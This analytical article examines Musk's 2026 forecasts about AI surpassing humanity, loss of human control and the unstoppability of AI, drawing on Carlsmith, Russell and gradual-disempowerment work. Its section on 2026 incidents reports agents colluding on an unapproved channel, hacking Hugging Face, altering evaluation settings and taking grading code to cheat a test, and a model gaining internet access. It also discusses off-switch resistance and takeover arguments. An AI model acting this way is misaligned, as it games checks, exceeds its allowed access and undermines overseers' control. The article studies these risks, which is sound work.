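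AI could exceed humanity by the hardware count years before it does half the world's thinking. Musk's reasoning is closer to the hardware count, though most listeners will have understood something closer to the share of work. Anyone who wants to hold him to his forecast in 2031 should specify now which measure they will use.

### Does intelligence add up?

A critic might reply that intelligence can't be added up across people. Two average people don't make a genius, and a billion people who can't solve an equation still can't solve it together. Much of what brains do, such as seeing, balancing and remembering familiar places, is also the same work repeated in 8 billion people. People share the results through speech and writing, which are slow. Adding up brains therefore exaggerates what humanity can do as a group, and would set the bar for AI too high.

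In another way, adding up brains sets the bar too low. People know different things and disagree with each other, so together they can correct mistakes that any one of them would make.

Despite the critic's objection, capacity and output can be added up even if ability can't. The combined muscle power of the human race is a meaningful quantity, though a million weak people can't together perform one Olympic lift. The hardware count adds capacity and the share of work adds output, so both measures still make sense. The objection does undermine the idea of a single mind 8 billion times as clever as a person, and Musk's comparison of people with chimpanzees relies on something like that idea.

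Millions of chips running copies of a few AI models are not one enormous intelligence either. The copies share their training, so they tend to share blind spots, and a million of them may all make the same mistake.

### Operations are not ability

Carlsmith gave the main objection to using his figure this way. It is the computing power that would be enough "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He was not estimating when AI would match people, and he wrote that even if his best guesses were right, that wouldn't mean such AI was coming soon.

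The history of computing supports his view. When he published in 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, enough for 400 brains on his central estimate, but nobody had software that made it as capable as one person. The top row of the table supports the same conclusion. If 10¹³ were the right figure and only operations mattered, AI would be equalling all of humanity this month, and there is no sign that it is.

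Hardware performance also depends on more than the number of operations a chip can perform. Carlsmith pointed out that a processor sits idle if memory can't supply it with data fast enough. Epoch's count uses each chip's theoretical peak speed, which real chips often fail to reach. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposes a measure for inference, the work of running a trained model, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

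The date also depends on which chips are counted. Companies use many of them to train new models, and others to recommend videos or choose advertisements. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, a quarter of the total. Counting only their chips would make the gap a factor of 1,000 and move the date to mid-2033. That count is too strict, because it leaves out Google, but it shows roughly how much the choice matters.

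In Musk's defence, software has improved enormously since 2020, so each computing operation now produces much more ability. Hardware has also become better at running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. On Li's measure, the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw operations grew 2.6-fold. If the gap with humanity closed at that faster rate, AI would catch up in 2029. However, the faster growth comes largely from one generation of new chips, and Li expects it to slow.

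Counting operations can overstate or understate what a machine can do. A chip with twice the operations of a brain may be useless at a waiter's job, yet write a program in a minute that would take an expert a day. This is a reason to treat the end of 2031 as a rough date for when the hardware might be sufficient, and to judge AI's intelligence by the work it does.

### Power and money

All the dates above assume that growth continues to an extraordinary scale. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, matching humanity would take 4 billion H100-equivalents.

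Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts. That is about 670 watts each, or roughly twice that with servers and buildings included. At the higher rate, 4 billion H100-equivalents would need about 5,300 gigawatts, more electricity than the world now generates.

Chips do become more efficient. Going by the power ratings in Epoch's sales data, the H100 does about 1.8 times as many operations per watt as its predecessor, the A100. Three more improvements of that size would reduce the requirement to about 900 gigawatts. In mid-2026 AI used tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even then, utilities would have about five years to find dozens of times as much power as the state uses.

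At about $25,000 each, the price in the same sales data, 4 billion H100s would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Google gets almost as much computing from a chip that costs it a little over $4,000, which would lower the total to less than $20 trillion. At 2.5-fold annual growth, buyers would acquire 60% of the chips in the final year, spending over $10 trillion that year even at Google's cost.

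AI companies' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment as well as chips, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch expected capital spending at five of the largest, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that, if trends continued, the largest single AI system would need two million chips and cost about $200 billion by 2030. Investors could conceivably provide $200 billion for one system, but raising fifty times as much, or $10 trillion, in a year would be harder.

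Musk proposes to get around the power shortage by running AI computers in orbit, where he argues that solar panels are five times as effective and cooling is easier. He estimates that the plan needs about 10,000 launches a year, while SpaceX's annual record is 165. He thought 20 to 30 of the company's Starship rockets could manage it, but Starship was still in development when he said so. His rockets tend to run late, so the plan is unlikely to solve the power shortage in time for his 2031 forecast.

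A better reply is that the slowdown has not clearly begun. Epoch AI found some signs that growth in chip sales had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. As long as that is true, companies have a reason to keep adding capacity.

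Slower growth would also only postpone the date. If AI compute doubled every year from the end of 2025, it would pass the central estimate for humanity at the end of 2033. If it doubled every two years, it would do so at the end of 2041. Musk's guess is right only if growth continues at roughly the present pace until 2031, which is the least likely part of the calculation because of the cost of power and chips.

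## The claim that humans will not be in control by 2036

About six and a half minutes into The Economist's recording, Minton Beddoes asked Musk, "You're sure that humans will no longer be in control in 10 years' time?" Musk answered, "I think it is unlikely." He added that if the gap in intelligence between AI and humans is vastly greater than the gap between AI and chimpanzees, it is hard to picture the chimpanzees being "in charge".

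Both halves of the answer are misworded. Taken literally, "it is unlikely" means that people will probably not lose control, and the comparison puts chimpanzees closer to AI than people are. Musk must have meant that the gap between AI and humans would be wider than the one between humans and chimpanzees. The transcript of the clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, has the same mistake, so it was probably his.

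The context makes his meaning clear. Less than a minute earlier, he had called it "an exercise in vanity" to think he would control an AI "vastly smarter than me". His chimpanzee comparison also makes sense only if humans have lost control. And in his February interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, which Patel published as *Elon Musk*, he said without any slip that he didn't think humans would control "something that is vastly more intelligent than humans".

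### The gorilla problem

The argument is much older than Musk's prediction. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a country that had destroyed its machines for fear that they would do so.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk recommended when it came out, Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, he wrote that chimpanzees survive "only because we deign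 to allow it".

Musk's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. By 2036, AI will be further above people in intelligence than people are above chimpanzees.
2. When one group is that much more intelligent than another, the more intelligent group is in control.
3. So by 2036, humans will probably not be in control.

Bostrom and Russell used the comparison with apes to argue for caution. Bostrom added that humans have an advantage gorillas lacked, because "we get to make the first move". Russell called the risk of losing control a problem because he thinks it may have a solution. Musk used the same comparison to make a forecast, which needs stronger support than a warning. Even a small chance of losing control is reason to be careful, but a forecast has to show that losing control is likely.

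### How wide a gap?

In July, Musk did not quantify the gap between AI and human intelligence. In February, he had told Patel that AI might exceed all human intelligence in "five or six years" and that the human share of total intelligence would eventually fall below 1%. He said he found it difficult to imagine people being in charge of AI by then.

Based on the count of computing operations, AI would have about 70 times the capacity of all human brains by July 2036, leaving people with about 1.4% of the total. So 2036 roughly fits Musk's threshold if the growth lasts. But he also gave Patel a much higher threshold, saying it would be foolish to expect to control AI once there was a million times more silicon intelligence than biological. By the same calculation, AI wouldn't reach that ratio until late 2046.

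A group with a small share of the intelligence can still be in charge, though. Ten directors can run a company of 100,000 staff with 0.01% of its brainpower, because the staff want their wages and know that the courts would back the board. The comparison with chimpanzees is about the gap in intelligence between two minds, and running more copies of an AI doesn't widen that gap.

That distance is hard to measure, because intelligence has many parts. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, has argued that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this does them little good. Russell is right, because an AI could be bad at many things and still take control if it were far ahead in the skills that bring power, such as science, engineering, persuasion and military strategy.

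The chimpanzee comparison is also weak because people can question an AI, test its work and use one AI to check another, while chimpanzees can't ask people what they are doing or why. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Patel raised the difficulty of checking an AI's work with Musk, using the example of an AI that designs a SpaceX engine in a way no human can verify and lies about having done it properly. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier". A test firing would show whether the engine worked, but it might not show what else the AI had done.

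### Does control follow intelligence?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith called the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled what happens to mice. Human control over other species is also limited, and people may owe it to culture and technology as much as to their brains. An uneducated person alone in the wild would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many places.

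The point about culture supports Musk's critics less than it seems to, because a new AI model learns from what people have already written and can use their tools. It doesn't have to spend thousands of years building up a culture first.

Carlsmith's more important objection is that people can steer the development of AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Companies choose what to train a model on, which behaviour to reward and whether to release it. He added that this control may not be adequate, and that the comparison with evolution is "somewhat sobering", since evolution selected people for having children, yet they invented contraception.

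Russell has proposed that developers build machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would make them more deferential and easier to control. Such a machine would have a reason to accept being switched off, since the person doing it might have information it lacked. If this worked, people could keep control of an AI far more intelligent than themselves, and Musk's argument would fail at its second premise. But the approach would have to keep working in machines much more capable than any that exist now.

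Other critics say that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to rule. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that nobody needs to build one in, because a machine can't achieve its goal, whatever it is, while switched off, and so has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, which are useful for almost any goal.

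Fortune's *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (Hackett, 2016) includes a clip from Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold* in which Musk gave a similar answer. He said the biggest risk was that AI would follow the will of the people who set its goals, rather than develop a will of its own. He gave the example of a hedge fund telling an AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio, and said the AI might buy defence stocks and start a war.

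Russell's reply shows that a machine needn't love power to seek it, but not that the machine will succeed. AI in 2026 depends on people to make its chips, run its power stations and repair its data centres. It also can't own a company or hold public office. Musk expects his humanoid robots to end the physical dependence, but in July they weren't yet good enough. The legal barrier may be weaker than the physical one, because an AI can get a lot done through a person who owns things and takes its advice.

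### Losing control without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people might give control to AI gradually, through decisions that are each sensible. The objections so far assume instead that AI would have to take control from people who wanted to keep it.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and governments have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give some weight to what people want. Voting gives people influence, and so does the threat of a strike or a tax revolt. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more kinds of work, each company has a reason to replace its staff, and any company that refuses may lose to one that doesn't. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens,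 much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Changes in one area also make the others worse, since companies with more money can buy more influence over laws and what people read.

People as a whole could end up with very little say even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

One reply is that people would notice and vote to stop it while their votes still counted. They could also use AI to defend their interests, as a good lawyer can protect someone from a large company. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each step looks attractive when people take it. A hospital that lets AI choose treatments may save lives, and a politician who proposed going back to human doctors would be asking voters to accept more deaths.

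People can lose control in two ways. They can lose control of an AI system, which then does things its developers didn't want and can't easily stop. Or they can lose control of society, and no longer decide things like who governs, what companies produce and when countries go to war. A laboratory can lose control of a system for a weekend while society carries on as usual. Kulveit and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which people lose control of society while developers still control their AI systems.

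Musk used "control" in two senses. When he spoke of the vanity of "controlling" a super-genius AI, he meant control of the system. When he said that control of companies won't matter once AI is in charge, he meant control of society. Gizmodo took him to mean that humans would no longer be in charge of the world. In its article, The Economist took him to mean that AI will control almost everything "eventually", a claim with no date.

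The distinction matters for his date because developers could lose control of a powerful system in an afternoon, while societies usually change more slowly. Elections, property and courts would have to come under new control or stop mattering. For people to lose control of society by 2036 through gradual handover, companies and governments would have to delegate most of their important decisions to AI by then, and AI would have to be good enough to take them on well before the deadline. A decade is a short time for that, even if Musk is right about how intelligent AI will be.

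Carlsmith was much less confident than Musk. He first estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems would seize power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. AI has advanced a great deal since then. His estimate also covers only power that AI takes against people's wishes, while Musk's prediction would come true even if people gladly handed over control. Still, Musk thinks losing control is more likely than not within ten years, while Carlsmith's estimate covered 49.

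### Truth-seeking as a safety measure

Since Musk doesn't expect people to control AI, he wants it to be kind. He told Minton Beddoes that people should try to make sure it "cares about humanity" and wants humans to be happy, and that he thought it probably would. He thought the most important thing for safety was for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, and that such an AI would "foster humanity".

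Musk didn't explain the connection in July, but he had spent several minutes on it with Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Musk said an AI with that mission would have to be truth-seeking, because it can't discover new physics if it is deluded. He said it would also be curious about everything, including what becomes of humanity. He finds Mars a bit boring compared with Earth because people are more interesting than rocks. He argued that the AI would keep humanity because wiping it out would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose all the information from watching people develop.

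Patel objected that humans also want to understand the universe, but they aren't helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees even though they could have exterminated them. Patel asked if that was the best case for humanity. In 2018, Musk had described the same arrangement to Axios as a warning, saying that even the jungles where other primates live are "sort of like big cages".

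Patel also brought up the physicists who worked for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, whose great success in seeking the truth about physics did not make them good people to give more power to. Musk answered that a scientist stuck in such a system doesn't necessarily believe in it, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who by Musk's account nearly died for saying that he wanted to go to the moon and not to make weapons. But von Braun did build missiles for Hitler, so if anything the example supports Patel, because it shows that someone can love the truth and still make weapons for such a regime.

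The philosophical objection goes back to David Hume, who argued in the 18th century that reason alone doesn't determine what anyone should want. Bostrom calls the modern version the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it becomes a better driver. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the machine might understand the trouble without having any goal of avoiding it.

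Truth-seeking would give an AI an accurate picture of what people value, but not a reason to value the same things. Curiosity might give it a reason to keep people around, but on terms they wouldn't choose. Scientists are curious about mice, for example, and keep many of them in conditions that are bad for the mice. An AI that found people interesting might prefer to study them under stress, or might decide, as Patel suggested, that it could make something more interesting out of them.

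Musk's example of AI going wrong has the same problem. He thinks that forcing an AI to say things it doesn't believe could drive it insane, and he finds this lesson in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he tells it, the ship's computer HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so it concludes that it must deliver them dead. HAL understands both orders and finds a way to obey them, but nobody has given it a reason to care whether the astronauts live.

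Honesty would help with safety, because an AI that tells people the truth about what it is doing is much easier to supervise. But an AI can be excellent at finding the truth and still lie about it. When Patel made this point, Musk said that people get fooled by other people all the time. He then offered a more practical remedy, building tools that look inside an AI and trace where a mistake or an attempt at deception began, and he praised Anthropic's work on them.

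Musk has promoted Grok as a truth-seeking AI, so its behaviour is the obvious evidence to examine. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. That July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that old instructions had become active again for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Those instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please". The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI acknowledged this and said that the model had been trying to align itself with the company.

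On those occasions Grok was copying its users or its owner rather than seeking the truth, so they don't refute the theory that a truth-seeking AI would be kind. But they do show that a few lines of instructions were enough to stop Grok from behaving like the truth-seeking AI xAI wanted. Musk's plan requires a company to give an AI the right character before it becomes too intelligent to correct, and his own company had not managed this reliably with a chatbot. He was modest about the plan when Patel pressed him, calling these things "only probabilities" and saying that trying was better than not trying.

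### The Culture

Musk recommended the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks for a sense of what life under a kind AI would be like. The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy, where hugely intelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds people live on. People don't need money or work, and they spend their long lives more or less as they please. Musk is a long-standing fan, and SpaceX has named the drone ships its rockets land on after ships in the books. In February he had told Patel that, if things turn out well, the future will probably resemble these books more than anything else.

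Minton Beddoes had started reading Iain M. Banks's Culture novels because of Musk and was partway through *Excession*. She didn't find that future "terribly appealing" because she didn't think humans had agency in it. Musk said they did. When she replied that it was minimal compared with that of the Minds, the novels' superintelligent AIs, he said humans had agency "in their small way".

He had conceded most of her point. People in the Culture are free in their private lives and vote on some large questions, including whether to go to war. But the Minds do nearly all the thinking behind such decisions, and nobody could remove them if they became hostile. Banks was writing fiction, so he could make the Minds stay benevolent for thousands of years, but Musk has to rely on truth-seeking to produce such Minds.

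Boucher and McAvan object more harshly in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman also say they like Banks, and argue that his utopia serves to justify "political authoritarianism in the present". They focus on Special Circumstances, the branch of the Culture that does its dirty work on other civilisations. Their argument is about how billionaires might use the novels, and is little evidence of whether AI will behave like a Mind. Minton Beddoes had a similar but simpler worry. She told Musk she was willing to agree that the world could end up like the Culture, but "I'm concerned about the road".

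### How well developers controlled their systems in 2026

When Musk spoke about AI far more intelligent than people, OpenAI was already having trouble with AI that had not reached that level.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in the week of the interview, involved many copies of OpenAI's models running as agents in a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI had said its models were trying to cheat on the test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the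 answers.

On 19 July, the day before Musk met Minton Beddoes, five of the agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the BBC it was a "wake-up call". In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging inadequate safeguards.

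This is good evidence for Russell against Pinker and LeCun. The agents broke into another company as a step towards passing a test, though nobody at OpenAI had given them an urge to dominate anyone. It is weaker evidence for Musk, because people discovered what the agents had done, investigated it and published the results within weeks.

The next failure came in September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures are sensible, but they also show how much the company had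 left to fix. The testing works only as long as the models report the weaknesses they find.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

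This evidence is staff opinion rather than measurement, and the people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But these employees have seen the models, which most of their critics haven't. Their doubts also make it harder to argue that companies will stay in control just because they design and own the systems.

These incidents concern control of AI systems, and none came close to making people lose control of society. Developers regained control each time, and no model prevented OpenAI from pausing its models in September. The 35-second switch is useful against an AI that doesn't anticipate it, but Russell expects a superintelligent AI to have "already thought of that possibility". Until such an AI exists, the switch still depends on someone at the company being willing to use it.

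## Why Musk said AI could not be stopped

Musk did not think anyone could switch off AI as a whole, and at times he thought nobody should. He gave his reasons about eight to twelve minutes into the interview, after Minton Beddoes pointed out that he had asked for a slowdown in 2023 and now seemed "very relaxed".

Musk replied that there was still some risk, but that he had decided to look on the bright side because "I can't see any way to really stop this incredible momentum". He said that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", since the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. Minton Beddoes took him to mean that AI was inevitable and that he had decided to go along for the ride. "Yes, pretty much," he said. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." Advanced Television ran the headline "AI is inevitable" as a quotation from Musk, but he had used the word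 "inexorable", and "inevitable" was Minton Beddoes' word.

Musk cited his own history as evidence. He said he had kept out of AI for a long time, but that founding OpenAI, and indirectly Anthropic, had only sped up its development. It seemed to him that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI". He said people could be sad about that or "join the club".

He was making three separate claims:

- No single person or company can stop AI.
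- No group of companies and governments can stop it.
- Stopping it would be a mistake.

Nearly all his evidence was about what one man could do, so it offers little support for the claims about governments and about whether stopping would be wrong.

### What one person can do

Musk is largely right that he couldn't stop AI alone. If SpaceXAI closed tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot would keep developing AI. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 delayed only its own models.

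Musk held this view even after he endorsed a slowdown that September. In October he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that no individual could stop a worldwide race. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of their podcast conversation, Musk says he could either watch from outside or take part. He thought taking part was more meaningful and might let him correct the technology's course.

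The OpenAI story is odd evidence that nobody can control the pace of AI, though. If founding one company sped up the whole field, then one person can change its pace. But speeding the field up is easier than slowing it down. The fastest company sets the pace, so a fast new competitor speeds everyone up, while a company that drops out from behind the leader changes little.

Musk could also have done more than he acknowledged to slow Anthropic, the company he thought was ahead. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and according to Huxiu, he told Isaacson that the arrangement had met an urgent need. Before agreeing to it, he met Anthropic's team to see whether anyone set off his "evil detector". If electricity is as scarce as he says, Anthropic would have struggled to find the same capacity elsewhere at short notice. Refusing the contract would probably have delayed Anthropic, though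 it wouldn't have stopped AI.

In August he gave a more competitive reason for joining in. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, for $60 billion. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) relayed a report in The Information that Musk had told Cursor's staff AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore called this self-serving and asked why it matters who builds AI first if nobody can control it.

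The first builder may be able to shape an AI's character before losing control of it, but that favours SpaceX only if SpaceX is better at shaping character than its rivals. Grok's record doesn't suggest that it is, and Musk told Minton Beddoes that everyone he had met at Anthropic seemed well-intentioned.

### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Isaacson has concluded that the people building AI feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026). Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had agreed to act differently.

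Suppose there are just two companies, A and B, and each can slow down or race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing, because it takes the market and gets 4 instead of 3. If B races, A still does better by racing, because it keeps up and gets 2 instead of 1. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could both have had 3 by slowing down.

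A company that slows down alone drops from 2 points to 1, while its rival gets 4. Musk is in this situation, and on these numbers he is right to think that slowing down alone is futile. But with the same payoffs, both companies have a reason to want an agreement. Suppose a government fines any company that races 2 points. Against a slow rival, racing now earns 2 and slowing down earns 3. Against a fast rival, racing earns 0 and slowing down earns 1, so each company slows down out of self-interest whatever the other does.

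In reality the fine would have to apply to at least half a dozen companies in two rival countries, and the governments would have to be able to tell who was racing. These obstacles are serious but practical, and Musk's history with OpenAI provides little evidence about them.

Musk's own beliefs also cast doubt on whether winning is worth the 4 shown in the table. If nobody will control the winning AI, winning might be worth only 2, and each company would prefer to slow down as long as the other did too. They would need to trust each other, but neither would be tempted to cheat. However, the winner could make a fortune for several years before it lost control, which is probably a large part of why they keep racing.

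### The day the government took Fable offline

Musk told Isaacson that governments are too slow, because a law takes years to write and AI models change within weeks. But about five weeks before Musk met Minton Beddoes, the US government had forced the best publicly available model offline in a day.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, PBS reported. On Friday 12 June, the day SpaceX's shares began trading, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic didn't, and just after 5 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use the models.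 Fortune (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

Minton Beddoes raised the episode with Musk, who said of the government's ability to block a model, "I think they should have that power". He also said that either Washington or Beijing could act to limit the release of a dangerous model. These views are hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing can stop AI's momentum.

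The order's limits help Musk's case. It covered only the use of two models from one American company, Anthropic, which remained free to train better ones. Anthropic also protested that the trick for getting past the safeguards was simple and that people could easily do the same with other models. If so, banning one company's product achieved little by itself. A real slowdown would have to cover training as well as release, and apply to everyone.

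### China

"Everyone" includes China, whose chances Musk rates highly. He told Minton Beddoes that China already has more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined, and he guessed that it would reach four times American output. (The comparison holds if Europe means the European Union. In 2024 China generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours and the other three about 9,000 combined.) He also praised its robot companies. China lacks advanced chips, but he said it was "closer than most people realise" to making the lithography machines that would end the shortage.

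Musk had been more hopeful for America in March 2025, when he said on Ted Cruz's podcast that it was "likely to win". After that, he said, the result would depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. One of the hosts said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". People who assume that the other side won't slow down see the race this way.

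Musk's facts about China make a good case against America stopping alone, since Chinese companies could carry on and the rest of the world could use their models. But they don't show that China would reject an agreement. To show that, he would need evidence that the Chinese government doesn't want one, or that it could cheat without anyone noticing, and he offered neither. He wanted Chinese companies to join his scheme for rivals to test each other's models, so he evidently thinks some cooperation is possible.

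If Musk is right about lithography, the chance of agreeing on a freeze is shrinking, which is a reason to negotiate soon. A country that expects to take the lead has less reason to accept a freeze. America could offer to relax its ban on chip exports in return for one, but that offer will be worth much less once China can make its own advanced chips.

### Chips and power

Musk's account of what drives AI also undermines his claim that nobody can hold it back. He says progress depends on chips and electricity. If he is right, and the American export ban has left China short of chips, then a government policy is already slowing AI in one of the two leading countries.

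Musk opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models because it wouldn't stop China from leading. That is a fair objection to banning a chatbot, but government limits on the chips and power he emphasised would work. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines for making chips. Large data centres need grid connections or their own power stations, and are too big to hide.

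There are ways around limits on chips and power. Kimi K3 shows that a company with few chips can learn to use them very well, so a cap on hardware may slow AI less than its designers hope. Chinese lithography machines would break the Dutch monopoly. Musk's plan to put data centres in orbit would free them from the power grid, but governments would still have to license the rocket launches. Such controls therefore seem more likely to slow AI than to stop it, and they might lose their effect within some years. But most people who want a slowdown aren't asking for a complete stop, and Musk's argument that nobody can stop AI doesn't rule out slowing it.

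### Earlier cases of restraint

People have held back from powerful technologies before. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. Researchers largely complied until the following February, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later, nine do. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

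Sceptics can answer each of these examples. The biologists paused for only months, when few companies had money at stake in the work. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons didn't prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of warheads. Editing embryos has never been a big business. AI is different because it could bring both enormous profits and military strength.

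They can also point to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The treaty had no inspectors, and a germ-weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

Bomb fuel is much harder to hide than a vial of anthrax, because making it takes large plants and specialised equipment. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide, since it takes vast numbers of special chips in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Once a model is trained, however, anyone with a copy can carry it on a few disks, which would be about as hard for inspectors to find as the anthrax. Governments could therefore more plausibly restrain the training of new models than recall those that have already spread. They might not agree to do so, since governments have both accepted and refused such restraints in the past.

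### The rocket question

Minton Beddoes tried twice to find out whether Musk still put the chance of annihilation by killer robots at 10 to 20%. The first time, he said only that the risk was "not zero". The second time, he said, "Well, in the long run, we're all dead, of course," and began talking about the heat death of the universe. He said that if everything ends that way, "it really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible".

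She objected that ten years isn't very long, and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him.

In The Economist's full recording, Musk answered, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." The transcript of *Elon Musk on AI* leaves out "let's say". He may have meant that he would fly, or he may have said "yes" only to acknowledge the question. Either way, he switched from whether to get on the rocket to how to feel if you can't get off. Trapped passengers may as well enjoy the view, but he gave no reason here to think the passengers are trapped.

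The figure comes from the Cruz podcast. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quoted his answer as "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years. The Singju Post's transcript has "Likely, maybe 10%" and ten years, but the transcriber seems to have missed a number before "likely". The Spectator's version is therefore probably more accurate, and Minton Beddoes was quoting his direct answer about annihilation rather than his remark about the glass. In July 2026 he gave no number or time period.

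If a risk *p* is spread evenly over *n* years, the risk in each year is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk comes to about 1.05% a year and a 20% risk to about 2.2%. Over five years, the figures are 2.1% and 4.4%. The even spread is a simplification. An AI that could kill everyone would have to be far more capable than today's, so most of the danger would presumably come towards the end.

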